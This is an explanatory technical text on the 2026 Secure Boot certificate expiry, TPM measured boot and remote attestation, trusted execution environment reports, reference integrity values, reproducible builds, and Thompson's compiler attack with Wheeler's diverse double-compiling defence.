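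Red Hat's *Secure Boot Certificate Changes in 2026* describes the same change for Linux. Red Hat, which publishes a version of Linux for businesses, released a new shim on 10 June with signatures from both the 2011 and 2023 certificates, so it starts on machines that trust either one. Later versions can be signed only under the 2023 certificate. A server that still trusts only the 2011 certificate will keep running its current shim, but it may be unable to start with the next one, even if that version fixes a serious flaw.

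Debian reports that some new computers have only the 2023 certificates, so they will not start older Linux releases. It blames Microsoft for leaving the change so late. Organisations commonly begin replacing a certificate halfway through its life, which here would have been around 2019. Microsoft created the new certificates in 2023 and did not start signing outside software with the new UEFI certificate until October 2025, eight months before the old one expired.

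### Machines that missed the change

Most PCs received the new certificates automatically. Microsoft (2026) said in February that almost all devices shipped in 2025 already had them. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about the Secure Boot update process* (2025) explains that Windows can still install the new certificates after the old ones expire, provided the computer starts and its firmware accepts the change.

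Microsoft (2026), a support page published five days after the first expiry, describes two groups of machines that cannot currently receive the update. For some, Microsoft has paused the update because of a known fault while it and the manufacturers work on a solution. Others are blocked by limitations in their hardware or firmware, and their manufacturers may have stopped supporting them. The page gives no count of either group. Microsoft cannot update these machines alone, because only the manufacturer can authorise changes at the root of the hierarchy.

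Dell's *Secure Boot Transition FAQ* rules out firmware updates for models whose service life ended before 1 January 2026, and Dell has also excluded two older generations of its servers. TechSpot reports that Lenovo will not update some of its unsupported products either. Dell says its older PCs may still get the certificates through Windows Update even without a firmware update. Windows Update writes the certificates to the lists in use without changing the firmware's factory settings.

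That arrangement can fail if the owner later resets the firmware, because the reset restores the factory lists, which contain only the 2011 certificates. By then Windows may be using a bootloader with a 2023 signature, which the firmware will not run. Microsoft provides a recovery tool, but the owner has to prepare it on a USB drive and start the machine from that drive.

Other machines failed for more mundane reasons. *UEFI Secure Boot Certificates*, from the documentation for the Linux firmware update tool fwupd, warns that a machine's storage may be too full or too fragmented to hold the new certificates. Red Hat reports that some HP and Fujitsu machines failed to start after receiving a new allowed list, so those models need new firmware first. An administrator at a Microsoft question session described computers that froze whenever the update ran.

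All the 2011 Secure Boot certificates had expired by 24 October, when Maldonado (2026) reported on the change in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*. Machines without the new certificates still started, but they no longer received fixes for their start-up software. Windows Latest judges that the danger remains small for most home users, because bootkits are complicated and their makers mostly target companies, governments and prominent people. The danger will grow as researchers find more flaws in old bootloaders, because these machines can't block any of them.

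### Who should hold the keys

Debian acknowledges that Microsoft's position as gatekeeper for Linux on most PCs is very unpopular with some people. In 2011, before the first machines with secure boot went on sale, the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control of their software, warned that manufacturers could use it to prevent people from installing systems of their choice. The foundation proposed calling that version "restricted boot". For Windows 8, Microsoft required manufacturers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn secure boot off and install their own keys, but it forbade manufacturers to offer the off switch on devices with ARM processors. With Windows 10, it let each manufacturer decide whether to offer the off switch on PCs.

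The security case for keeping bootloader approval with the manufacturer and Microsoft is that a computer has trouble telling its owner from an intruder who has the owner's password. If any administrator could approve a new bootloader from within Windows, an intruder with administrator access could approve a bootkit. Central control also delivers revocations of dangerous bootloaders to people who don't know what a bootloader is and wouldn't maintain a list themselves. Although Debian has complained about the 2026 change, it tells its users to leave secure boot on because it helps against malware that persists through a restart.

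Advocates of owner control reply that whoever holds the keys decides what people may run on machines they have paid for. Linux publishers need a competitor's signature to reach ordinary PCs. Edge (2025) points out in *Linux and Secure Boot certificate expiration* that users depend on that signature whether they know it or not, and may also depend on a hardware maker that has little reason to update an old product. A commenter on OSnews suggests that each machine should have its own root keys, or that the operating system's installer should add the key it needs. The commenter uses personal keys, but admits that the process is far too complicated and that nothing else will start on the machine unless secure boot is turned off.

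The failures above give each side some support. Debian notes that the 2026 expiry did not affect people who rely only on their own keys. An allowed list with only one signer also exposes its owner to far fewer flawed bootloaders, and PKfail showed that manufacturers can be careless with the most powerful key on the machine. But owners with their own keys must follow security news and revoke old software themselves. If they remove Microsoft's certificates, a graphics card with a Microsoft-signed driver may stop working during start-up, and on some machines this leaves them without a display while they try to repair the mistake.

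Much of the conflict goes away if owners can replace the keys but have to be physically present to do it. Requiring physical presence keeps out remote intruders, and owners who don't want the responsibility can leave the factory keys in place. It does not protect against a thief or a dishonest repairer who has the machine, and the arrangement depends on manufacturers continuing to offer the option.

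However, owner control may give a third party reason to worry. Suppose a customer rents a server from an operator who holds its platform key. The operator can approve any software, and the server will still start normally with secure boot on. Before trusting the server with confidential data, the customer would need to know which keys it accepted and which software it ran. Secure boot only allows or blocks software, so it leaves the customer no record of either.

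## Measured boot and remote attestation

A customer renting a server needs a record of the software it started with, and measured boot produces one. Each stage of start-up measures the next by hashing it, and the TPM stores the hashes. Measured boot does not block anything, so a machine with a malicious bootloader still starts, but the bootloader cannot remove its own hash from the TPM. A verifier can later request a signed report of the hashes from the TPM. Many machines use secure boot and measured boot together.

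### How a register accumulates measurements

A TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs), each just large enough for one hash. A typical TPM has 24 of them, and the ones for start-up contain only zeros after a restart. Software cannot write a value of its choice into these registers. It can only extend a register, which means that the TPM joins the old value to a new measurement, hashes the result and stores it:

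new value = H(old value, measurement).

In a real TPM, H is a function such as SHA-256. A toy hash makes the arithmetic easier to follow:

H(a, b) = (10a + 7b + 3) mod 97,

where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. Suppose the approved firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 12, 25 and 40. The register starts at 0 and changes as follows:

- Firmware: H(0, 12) = 87
- Bootloader: H(87, 25) = 1048 mod 97 = 78
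- Kernel: H(78, 40) = 1063 mod 97 = 93

A verifier that knows the approved software therefore expects 93. Altering the bootloader changes the final value, and so does measuring the same software in a different order:

| Measurements | After the first | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 25, 40 (approved) | 87 | 78 | 93 |
| 12, 26, 40 (altered bootloader) | 87 | 85 | 66 |
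| 12, 40, 25 (last two swapped) | 87 | 86 | 68 |

A register's value can identify a sequence of measurements as long as nobody can, in practice, find two sequences with the same value. Osborn and Challener (2013) describe the sequence as unique, but many sequences must share each value because there are more possible sequences than values. SHA-1, the only hash function in the older TPM 1.2, no longer meets this condition, so Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay recommend TPM 2.0 in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*. If an attacker could prepare a malicious file with the same hash as an approved one, attestation would not detect the substitution.

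### Why later software cannot restore the approved value

The altered bootloader's measurement is 26. The firmware measures it before running it, so the register already contains 85 when the bootloader takes control. The bootloader can then record false measurements of everything that follows. It could start a malicious kernel and record the approved kernel's measurement, 40, but the register would then contain 66. To reach 93, it would have to record a measurement m for which H(85, m) = 93.

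With the toy hash, this takes a line of algebra. The answer is m = 30, because 850 + 210 + 3 = 1063, which leaves a remainder of 93. An intruder who recorded 30 instead of 40 would escape detection. SHA-256 has no such shortcut because it is preimage resistant, so the intruder would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ measurements one after another.

The intruder could instead try to empty the register and record 12, 25 and 40 from the beginning. The TPM prevents this by clearing the start-up registers only when it restarts. The design must ensure that the measurement root then runs first.

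When a computer wakes from sleep, the firmware has the TPM restore the register values it saved beforehand instead of measuring everything again. If the operating system never triggered that save, the registers start empty, and malicious software could fill them with the approved sequence of measurements. *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (Yao and Zimmer, 2020) describes how a widely used open-source firmware defends against this by recording an error marker in registers 0 to 7, which keeps them from reaching their approved values until the computer restarts properly.

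### What a PC records

If a PC put every measurement into one register, any change would alter the only value available. The PC standard therefore divides measurements among several registers, generally using even numbers for code and odd numbers for settings:

| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The manufacturer's firmware and its settings |
| 2 and 3 | Drivers from expansion cards and their settings |
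| 4 and 5 | The bootloader, attempts to start it, and its settings |
| 7 | The secure boot keys and lists, and the entries that approved the software |
| 8 and 9 | Measurements by the bootloader, including parts of the operating system |
| 10 | Measurements by the running operating system |

The server's customer can see from registers 4 and 8 which software started, and from register 7 which keys the server accepted. In the PKfail case, an intruder who used the leaked test key to approve a new signer would have changed register 7, even though secure boot still showed as on.

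Firmware must leave out anything that changes between starts, such as the clock, fan speed or battery level, or the final value would be different every time. Yao and Zimmer also exclude serial numbers and other data that could identify a particular machine or its owner.

Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* uses register 0 of a virtual machine with AMD's SEV as an example. Three measurements go into the register: the firmware's version name, a code for the type of memory protection, and a marker that ends the sequence. The register's SHA-256 value begins with 0c3684a7 after the first measurement, 509f590b after the second, and a0b5ff33 after the third. On a machine that uses Intel's TDX, the final value begins with 0cca9ec1, although only one byte of the input is different.

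The example also shows that a register can reveal changes only in the data hashed into it. This one contains a hash of the firmware's version name, not its code, so altered firmware that gave the same version name would produce the same value. The hardware measurements described at the end of this section cover the code itself.

### Requesting a signed report

A TPM's signed report of its registers is called a quote. The TPM signs it with an attestation key, which it uses only for statements it produced itself. If a general-purpose key could sign quotes, an intruder could write a false quote and have the TPM sign it.

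The verifier must first establish that the attestation key belongs to a genuine TPM. Each TPM also has an endorsement key, with a certificate from the TPM's manufacturer. (The section on hardware roots of trust explains how manufacturers give chips their keys.) In the procedure Yao and Zimmer describe, the verifier checks this certificate, then uses the public endorsement key to encrypt a random secret along with details of the attestation key. Only the TPM with the matching private key can decrypt the secret, and it releases the secret after checking that the attestation key matches those details. A correct reply therefore shows that both keys belong to the same TPM. Makers of network equipment can avoid this exchange by installing certificates that give the same serial number for the device's identity and its attestation key.

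The verifier can then request a quote:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number that it will use only once, and specifies which registers it wants to know about.
2. The TPM reads those registers, combines their values with the nonce and signs the result.
3. Ordinary software on the machine returns the quote, the certificates and an event log, which lists the individual measurements.
4. The verifier checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce.
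5. It recalculates the register values from the event log and compares them with the quote.
6. It applies a policy to decide whether the listed software and settings are acceptable.

Each check prevents a different kind of deception:

| Check | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Endorsement | A program could imitate a TPM and sign quotes with a key of its own |
| Signature | An intruder could change the register values on the machine or on their way to the verifier |
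| Nonce | The machine could return an old quote from before the intrusion |
| Event log | The machine could send a false list of what it ran |
| Policy | The verifier could accept a genuine quote from a machine running malicious or outdated software |

The verifier does not have to trust the operating system that relays these messages. An intruder who controls it can withhold the quote but cannot change it without invalidating the signature. Withholding it achieves little, because a relying party should deny access until it receives a satisfactory result. The intruder could also forward the request to an uncompromised machine, a more serious attack that a later section covers.

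### Replaying the event log

The event log is an unsigned file, so an intruder can edit it. The verifier checks for edits by replaying the log. It starts a simulated register at zero, extends it with each listed measurement in order, and compares the result with the signed value.

Suppose the machine with the altered bootloader sends a log that lists 12, 25 and 40. The verifier calculates 93 from it, but the TPM has signed 66, so the log must be false. If the intruder sends the true log instead, the values agree, but the log lists 26, which does not match any approved bootloader.

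For firmware and other early software, a verifier may not need the log. These components run one at a time in a fixed order, so each approved version produces a known final value. An operating system runs many programs at once, and their order varies from one start to the next. According to Fedorkow and colleagues, a register that records these programs may never have a single correct value and may contain thousands of measurements. The verifier then has to confirm that the log is complete and judge each entry separately.

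Replaying an event log confirms its hashes but not the descriptions beside them, because only the hashes enter the register. An intruder could therefore change an entry's description and keep its hash. Google Cloud recommends reading event logs with established software, partly because of a known vulnerability involving these descriptions.

The policy determines what a difference from the expected values means, because measurements alone can't settle it. Yao and Zimmer give the example of a computer whose firmware code and secure boot lists match the expected values but whose settings do not, probably because somebody has changed an option in the firmware menu. If only the lists match, somebody has installed different firmware, which could be a routine update. Fedorkow and colleagues mention a device that started from a removable drive, which some administrators would treat as a security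 violation and others as an authorised repair.

### How recent is the evidence?

A matching nonce shows that the TPM signed the quote after the verifier chose the nonce. If the verifier sent it at time t₀ and judges the quote at time t₁, it can limit the age of the signature by requiring

t₁ − t₀ < limit.

But the machine may have taken the measurements months earlier, when it last started. Birkholz and colleagues describe an extended version in which the machine also reports d, the time between taking a measurement and signing the evidence. The verifier then requires

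(t₁ − t₀) + d < limit.

This helps only if the verifier has reason to trust the machine's value for d. Even a recent measurement of start-up software cannot reveal an intrusion that happened after the software started running.

Nonces also require the verifier to contact each machine and store each nonce it sends. A machine could instead put a signed timestamp in its evidence, but this needs a trustworthy clock, which many trusted execution environments lack. Alternatively, a central service could broadcast a new identifier at intervals for every machine to include in its evidence. This suits large groups of machines, but an attacker who delays the broadcasts to a verifier can make old evidence appear current, even if the verifier checks the broadcasts' order and origin.

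Some devices can act on this evidence automatically. Birkholz and colleagues describe a protected timer that restarts a device unless the timer regularly receives fresh, satisfactory attestation results. Without the timer, malicious software could block restarts to keep the owner from installing a security update.

### Sealing a key to a measured state

A TPM can also act on measurements without a remote verifier. A computer's owner can seal a key so that the TPM releases it only when chosen registers contain specified values. Intel's examples are the keys for virtual private networks and for BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows.

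Suppose the owner of the toy computer seals the disk key to the value 93. When the approved software starts, the register reaches 93, the TPM releases the key, and the computer can read its disk. With the altered bootloader, the register contains 66, so the TPM does not release the key. The intruder controls the start-up process but cannot decrypt the disk.

An owner can apply the same restriction to the attestation key. *Remote Attestation Best Known Methods*, a guide from the open-source TPM project tpm2-software, describes a procedure in which the TPM can use that key only when the registers are in an approved state. A machine with the wrong software then cannot produce a quote, so it cannot pass as sound, but the verifier does not learn what changed.

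A legitimate update can lock the owner out of a disk whose key is sealed, because a new bootloader changes the register value just as a malicious one would. To prevent this, the updating program can calculate the new value beforehand and seal the key to that value as well. The owner still needs a recovery key in case the calculation is wrong.

Google Cloud advises anyone basing a policy on particular register values to choose stable registers, such as 0 or 7. Register 7 records which certificate approved the bootloader rather than the bootloader's exact code, so it usually stays the same when the publisher releases a new version. But it also stays the same if an intruder installs an older, flawed bootloader approved by the same certificate, and that bootloader could then obtain a key sealed only to register 7. Sealing the key to register 4 as well would detect the substitution, but the owner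 would have to reseal the key after every bootloader update. Changes to the secure boot lists alter register 7 itself, so the 2026 certificate replacement also required people to reseal keys that depended on that register.

Sealing controls only the release of a key. Once the TPM has released a disk key to the operating system, it cannot take the key back if an intruder breaks in later.

### Passports and background checks

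In these examples, the verifier often makes the final decision as well. In larger systems, the relying party may be a separate server that cannot interpret a TPM quote. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to connect the verifier and the relying party, called the passport model and the background-check model.

In the passport model, a machine sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result, which it keeps and presents to relying parties as a traveller presents a passport at a border. In the background-check model, the machine sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier and receives the result directly, much as an employer contacts an applicant's former workplaces.

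A hospital could use either model to protect its patient records. In the passport model, a doctor's computer would send its evidence to the hospital's checking service in the morning, then send the result to several record servers during the day. In the background-check model, each server would forward the computer's evidence to the checking service.

| | Passport | Background check |
|---|---|---|
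| Who keeps the result | The machine being checked | The relying party |
| Who chooses the verifier | The machine and the relying party must agree on one | The relying party |
| Who receives the evidence | The verifier | The relying party and the verifier |
| If the verifier is unavailable | The machine can use an existing result until it expires | New checks have to wait |

In both models, the relying party has to trust the verifier. The relying party stores the verifier's public key, or that of an authority that certifies the verifier, as a trust anchor. The verifier has to trust the manufacturers that endorse the hardware and whoever supplies the reference values. Neither party has to trust the machine to report its own condition accurately. In the passport model, the machine can deliver the verifier's result itself because changing the result would invalidate the verifier's signature.

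In the passport model, the relying party has to assume that nothing important has changed since the verifier issued the result. A long validity period reduces the verifier's workload but gives a newly compromised machine more time to use its old result. The relying party can set a shorter limit if the records are sensitive.

Background checks make it easier to demand new evidence, but the machine's owner may have to trust more people with it. Evidence can reveal that a computer has outdated firmware, which would help an attacker choose how to attack it. The relying party can read the evidence too, unless the machine encrypts it for the verifier.

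A relying party can also ask the verifier to attest to its own software before accepting its results. This helps protect against a compromised verifier, but the relying party then needs its own trust anchors and reference values to check the verifier's evidence.

The choice of verifier matters most when the machine's operator may be dishonest. Google Cloud's customers can use Google's verification service, Intel's, or one they build themselves. A customer who wants protection from Google gains less if Google judges the evidence from its own machines.

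### Reports from a trusted execution environment

A TPM quote from a cloud server can cover the provider's firmware, operating system and hypervisor. Even if every measurement matches, the customer has to trust all this software, because a flaw in it could expose the customer's data. The software is part of the customer's trusted computing base, all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

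A trusted execution environment (TEE) makes the trusted computing base smaller, because its attestation report covers only the program or virtual machine it isolates. The hypervisor still loads the virtual machine and decides when it runs, but the customer doesn't need to trust the hypervisor with the data.

Asad and colleagues explain how AMD's SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine. The hypervisor supplies the initial memory in small blocks called pages, and the security processor updates a running hash, D, for each one:

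Dᵢ = SHA-384(Dᵢ₋₁, SHA-384(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ).

This follows the same principle as extending a TPM register. The calculation includes the address because identical code can behave differently if the hypervisor loads it in the wrong place. It leaves out the contents of a few pages, including one where the security processor puts new random keys at every launch. Measuring those keys would change the result each time, so nobody could predict the correct value.

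When the last page is loaded, the security processor fixes the final value and the virtual machine starts. The machine can then request a report, about one kilobyte long, which the security processor signs with the versioned key described earlier. The request can include 64 bytes of the machine's own data, such as a nonce sent by a verifier, as with a TPM. The machine can also supply the hash of a public key newly created for an encrypted connection. The customer then knows that the connection ends inside the measured virtual machine rather than in the hypervisor that carries the messages.

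The verifier needs to have a trusted copy of AMD's root key beforehand, because an attacker on the network could replace a key downloaded during the check. Besides validating the signature, the verifier checks that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate, that the firmware is recent enough, that debugging is off, and that the measurement matches the expected value.

By the time a customer receives a report with a wrong measurement, the altered virtual machine has already run. SEV-SNP has an optional safeguard that, like secure boot, checks a signed value before launch. The customer signs a block of data containing the expected measurement and gives it to the hypervisor in advance. If the final measurement is different, the security processor does not let the virtual machine start. The report includes a hash of the customer's signing key, so a verifier can detect whether the operator left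 out the signed block.

The launch measurement covers only what the hypervisor loads first. This always includes the virtual machine's firmware, and one common arrangement adds the kernel, its initial files and its start-up settings. The measurement does not cover programs the machine later reads from disk or downloads. The measured kernel can continue the chain by checking each disk block against a known hash, or the machine can record later measurements in another set of registers.

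The protection of those registers depends on the technology. Many cloud machines have a virtual TPM, a program that imitates the chip. On Google Cloud, the provider's hypervisor manages it:

| Technology | Where the firmware measurement is | Where later measurements are |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV | Virtual TPM | Virtual TPM |
| AMD SEV-SNP | AMD's security processor | Virtual TPM |
| Intel TDX | Intel's TDX module | Intel's TDX module |

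With the older SEV, all the measurements depend on software that Google controls. With SEV-SNP, a customer who worries about the hypervisor can rely on the firmware measurement but not on the later ones. Intel's TDX protects both the firmware measurement and the later ones from the hypervisor. Asad and colleagues describe another solution for SEV-SNP, in which a small, more privileged program inside the protected virtual machine provides the virtual TPM. The security processor measures this program at launch, so the customer can check it too.

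A TEE lets customers remove the hypervisor and the provider's main operating system, management software and administrators from the trusted computing base. Customers still depend on the chip maker's hardware, firmware and handling of keys, and on the code they load themselves. They also have to trust whoever houses the machine, which in most clouds is the same provider, not to attack the hardware physically.

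## Where reference values come from

A verifier that receives a genuine TPM quote still needs to know which register values to expect. TPMs have been standard for about twenty years and are in virtually every business laptop and server, but nobody has built a public database of known-good values. Ryan Hurst, who worked on firmware transparency at Google, explained why in *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* (Unmitigated Risk, April 2026).

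### Too many correct values

Hurst gives the example of an organisation whose servers run 3 versions of the firmware, 2 bootloaders, 4 kernels and 3 initial disk images (the temporary files that a Linux kernel uses before it can read the main disk). Any combination may be legitimate, so one model of server has

3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72

valid sets of register values. Five models have 5 × 72 = 360. The kernel's start-up options also affect the registers, and there are so many possible settings that no list could cover them all.

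The order of measurements can also vary. According to Unmitigated Risk, identical software on identical hardware may set up its drivers or find attached devices in a different order each time it starts, which changes the final value. Fedorkow and colleagues instead expect a fixed order from early software, but they are writing about routers and similar equipment and exclude devices that the user assembles from several manufacturers' parts. Their expectation may hold for a router but fail for a server full of expansion cards.

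Some measurements are also hard for an outsider to interpret. The event log often identifies a block of firmware only by its size and memory address. Dell records its own settings in register 6 in an undocumented format, and interpreting the measurements from Intel's management subsystem requires Intel's private documentation. A verifier can see that one of these values has changed but can't tell whether the change matters.

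### What organisations do instead

Hurst describes four practices, from the strongest assurance to the weakest:

| Practice | What the verifier accepts | After a software update |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Register values on a fixed list | Somebody has to add the new values |
| Event-log policy | A log that agrees with the quote and contains only acceptable entries | Somebody has to approve the new component, unless a general rule already covers it |
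| Signed baseline | Any register values signed with a trusted key | The security team signs the new values |
| Hardware identity only | Any machine with a recognised TPM | Nothing changes |

Exact matching works well for a trusted execution environment that always loads the same image, because there is only one correct measurement. On ordinary servers, most large organisations replay the event log and check each entry separately, which requires far fewer reference values. The server model with 72 valid combinations needs only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 approved hashes, one for each component. The attestation services of Intel, Google and Microsoft all use event logs.

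A signed baseline is easier to maintain, and an owner can seal a disk key to the signing key so that an update does not lock the disk. But anyone who obtains the signing key can approve any software. Checking only the hardware's identity takes the least work, but it would let through a genuine server running a malicious bootloader.

Most organisations that need reference values record them from their own machines. They set up a computer they believe is clean, start it and save its measurements as the baseline. If the computer was already compromised, the verifier will accept the compromised state as correct. In the toy example from the previous section, a machine with the approved software had the register value 93, and one with an altered bootloader had 66. If the owner recorded the baseline from the altered machine, the verifier would accept 66 and reject every clean machine, which might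 lead somebody to investigate. But if a supplier had put the same malicious firmware in every server before delivery, all the servers would match the baseline and the verifier would raise no alarm. A baseline recorded this way can show that a machine has changed since the recording, but not that it was sound at the time.

### Signed reference manifests

A component's manufacturer is better placed to know its correct measurement. It can list the expected hashes for each release in a signed file, called a reference integrity manifest. The verifier can get this file from the manufacturer or from the device being checked. Fedorkow and colleagues let routers carry their own manifests, so that two routers can check each other without a central server. The Ivanti checker also kept its list on the device, where intruders rewrote it and signed it with their own key. The router's manifest is safer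 because the other router checks the signature with a public key it already holds.

A server contains parts from many companies, and its verifier may need a manifest from each. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format, CoRIM, for these files. Ideally, each company describes only the components it knows best. A manifest can specify an exact hash, or a minimum security version number so that one entry also covers later releases. It can also describe states that a machine should not be in, and include test results or certifications. On 1 November 2026, the format was still a draft in the last round of comments from its working group.

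No one has to publish reference values just because a format for them exists. Fedorkow and colleagues write that software suppliers "MUST" provide signed reference values, but their document is informational and covers only network equipment. Hurst finds that most manufacturers publish none, and thinks the most helpful change would be for companies such as Dell, HP, Lenovo and Intel to publish signed measurements with every firmware release.

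Even a complete set of manifests would show only which files the suppliers had approved. To find out what a file does, an outsider has to connect it with source code that people can read.

### Rebuilding software from source

Few people review the instructions that a compiler produces from source code. An intruder who controls the machines that run the compiler can therefore add malicious code that appears nowhere in the source. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* cites SolarWinds, where malware in the company's build system inserted a backdoor into its Orion software.

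A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. Outsiders can then rebuild a release, hash the result and compare the hash with the published reference value. If several rebuilders get the same hash but it differs from the supplier's, either the supplier's build went wrong or it used different source code.

Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. Some record the date, the time zone or the name of the folder they ran in, which changes the hash. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that helps developers remove such differences, describes an example in its May report. The build process for the search program grep downloaded translations from the internet, and one user who rebuilt grep did not get the published file, although an automated rebuilding service had.

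Success rates vary enormously between collections of software. The Debian figure below is from the Reproducible Builds dashboard, those for Nix and Docker from the project's Reproducible Builds (2026) report for February, and those for F-Droid and Python from its Reproducible Builds (2026) report for July:

| Software | What people tried to rebuild | Share identical |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release | All packages for ordinary PCs | 95.4% |
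| Nix, another large collection | More than 80,000 packages | Over 90% |
| F-Droid, a source of Android apps | 18,904 app versions that had been reproducible when published | 94% of the 83% that could still be built |
| Python packages from the PyPI registry | Popular releases, using two rebuilding tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |
| Docker images, which package a program with its surroundings | Images from a sample of GitHub projects | 2.7% with no change to the build settings |

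Debian's figure comes from a stress test, which builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions. A second service tries to reproduce the files that Debian distributes. Only this service can expose a compromised build system, because the stress test doesn't check the distributed files and can pass even if an intruder has altered them. In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian would block new packages that the second service could not reproduce and existing packages that stopped being reproducible. Gevers later added that developers could apply for exceptions. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) covers a demonstration of a Debian system that installs only reproducible packages.

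The F-Droid study, by Denise Nanni and colleagues, shows that software can become harder to reproduce over time. Only about 78 per cent of the app versions (94 per cent of 83 per cent) still gave identical files. Missing dependencies, the outside components an app needs, caused 76 per cent of the failed builds. Anyone who wants to check an old reference value therefore has to keep the old tools and components.

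The low figure for Python matters for AI because Python is the default language for working with AI models. Jens Dietrich and colleagues wrote a program that compares rebuilds with published packages and ignores differences it can show to be harmless. Among rebuilds with equivalent source code, it found that 60.2 per cent from one tool and 78.9 per cent from the other were equivalent to the published package. But the hashes still differ, so a verifier using this result must trust the program to identify harmless differences correctly. For Docker, Oreofe Solarin could build an image from only 56 per cent of 2,000 sampled projects. Changing the build settings made another 18.6 per cent of these images reproducible, but 78.7 per cent were still not reproducible.

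The rebuilders also need the same source code that the reviewers read. Yan Li and colleagues tried to match each release of 2,984 popular Python packages with a point in its project's public history. The usual method, which relies on version labels, failed for about 15 per cent of them. In those cases, a reviewer might read one version of the code while a rebuilder compiles another.

For builds that developers cannot make reproducible, André Arko and Amean Asad propose Kettle, which compiles the software inside a trusted execution environment and records the source code, the tools and the hash of the result. The processor then signs a report containing a hash of that record. A customer can check this evidence without repeating the build, but has to trust the processor's maker. An operator with an extracted signing secret, like the one from AMD's Milan, could also forge the report. Javier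 Ron and Martin Monperrus avoid special hardware by having the build produce a mathematical proof that a particular compiler turned particular source code into the finished file. Neither method detects a malicious compiler.

### Thompson's compiler attack

Rebuilders usually can't detect a malicious compiler, because they tend to use the same compiler as the supplier. If that compiler adds malicious code, they all get the same malicious file and agree that it is correct. In 2015 a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for writing apps, put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps. Developers could solve that problem by installing the real Xcode.

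Ken Thompson's attack, from the lecture published in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, is much harder to remove. It relies on the fact that developers normally use an existing version of a compiler to compile the next one. Thompson's version worked like this:

1. Thompson changed the compiler's source code so that it would recognise the system's login program and add a secret entrance to it.
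2. A second change made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes to that.
3. Thompson compiled this source code once, which produced a doctored compiler.
4. Thompson then restored the original source code.

Anyone who read the source code afterwards would find nothing wrong with it, but compiling it with the doctored compiler would produce another doctored compiler, which would do the same to the next version.

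Paul Karger and Roger Schell had already described the danger in 1974, in a security review for the US Air Force. Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. A mistake in his code, which a more careful attacker would avoid, made their compiler grow by one byte each time they recompiled it. The group noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until the self-copying stopped, but Thompson was not sure they ever understood what had happened.

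### Diverse double-compiling

In a short message in 1998, Henry Spencer suggested a way to detect the attack. David A. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) developed the idea into a full method, which uses a second compiler to check the first.

Let A be the compiler under test and a its published source code. The publisher says that it made A by compiling a with an earlier compiler, P, whose source code is p. If c(s, X) stands for the result of compiling source code s with compiler X, the publisher's claim is

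A = c(a, P).

The tester needs a, p and a different compiler, T, preferably from an unrelated supplier. The test has three steps:

1. Compile the earlier compiler's source code with T: stage 1 = c(p, T).
2. Compile the source code of A with the result: stage 2 = c(a, stage 1).
3. Compare stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

Stage 1 and P will almost certainly be different files, because different compilers translate the same source code into different instructions. But both are translations of p, so they should do the same thing when they run. They should produce the same file when they compile the source code a, so stage 2 should be identical to A.

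If A contains Thompson's attack, some of its instructions do not come from a. An honest T would not add them to stage 1, so stage 1 would not add them to stage 2, and the comparison would fail. To escape detection, the attacker would also have to corrupt T so that it reproduced exactly the same hidden instructions. The tester can choose T long after the attacker has acted, repeat the test with several compilers, or write a new one. T can be slow and produce slow programs, since the tester needs it only to compile p.

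The test rests on several assumptions:

- Nothing malicious in T, the computer that runs the test, the comparison program or the tools that fetched the files affects the result.
- T interprets p as its authors intended, including any non-standard features of the programming language.
- The compiler that p describes always gives the same output for a, whichever machine it runs on.
- The tester knows exactly how the publisher built A.

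Wheeler used an automated theorem prover to show, under five assumptions, that if stage 2 matches A, then A corresponds to its source code. Proving that an honest publisher's compiler will always match requires nine assumptions. A match is therefore strong evidence, but a mismatch may have an innocent explanation that takes a long time to find.

Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including a small C compiler. Two were small Lisp compilers by another researcher, Goerigk, one of which contained a deliberate attack on a login program. Both could recompile themselves correctly from clean source code, so the usual self-test did not distinguish them. The double-compiling test produced a match for the uncorrupted compiler but not for the corrupt one. Comparing the corrupt compiler with stage 2 then revealed the extra code, which checked for a login program.

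The largest test was on GCC, the standard C compiler on most Linux systems. Wheeler could not use the copy that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, because its developers had not recorded enough about how they built it. He built a fresh copy of GCC 3.0.4 instead and used Intel's compiler as T. The first comparison failed, and Wheeler eventually traced the failure to a flaw in GCC's build instructions, which reused a library instead of recompiling it as documented. With the instructions corrected, the two results were identical bit for bit. The experiment showed that the method works on a large compiler, but it did not check the copies of GCC that people were using at the time. It also left out the separate programs that GCC relies on, such as the assembler and linker, where an attacker could hide similar code.

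A compiler that passes can still contain malicious code or mistakes, but only if its source code contains them too. People still have to read the source, but they no longer have to examine the compiled instructions.

### Starting from a program people can check

Developers can also build a compiler up from almost nothing instead of testing an existing one. They begin with a program that does little more than translate a very simple language and is small enough for a person to check every byte by hand. They write a slightly more capable translator in that language, use it to build the next, and continue until they have an ordinary compiler. Anyone can read the source code of each later stage, and an attacker would have to hide a Thompson attack in the first program or in the system that runs it.

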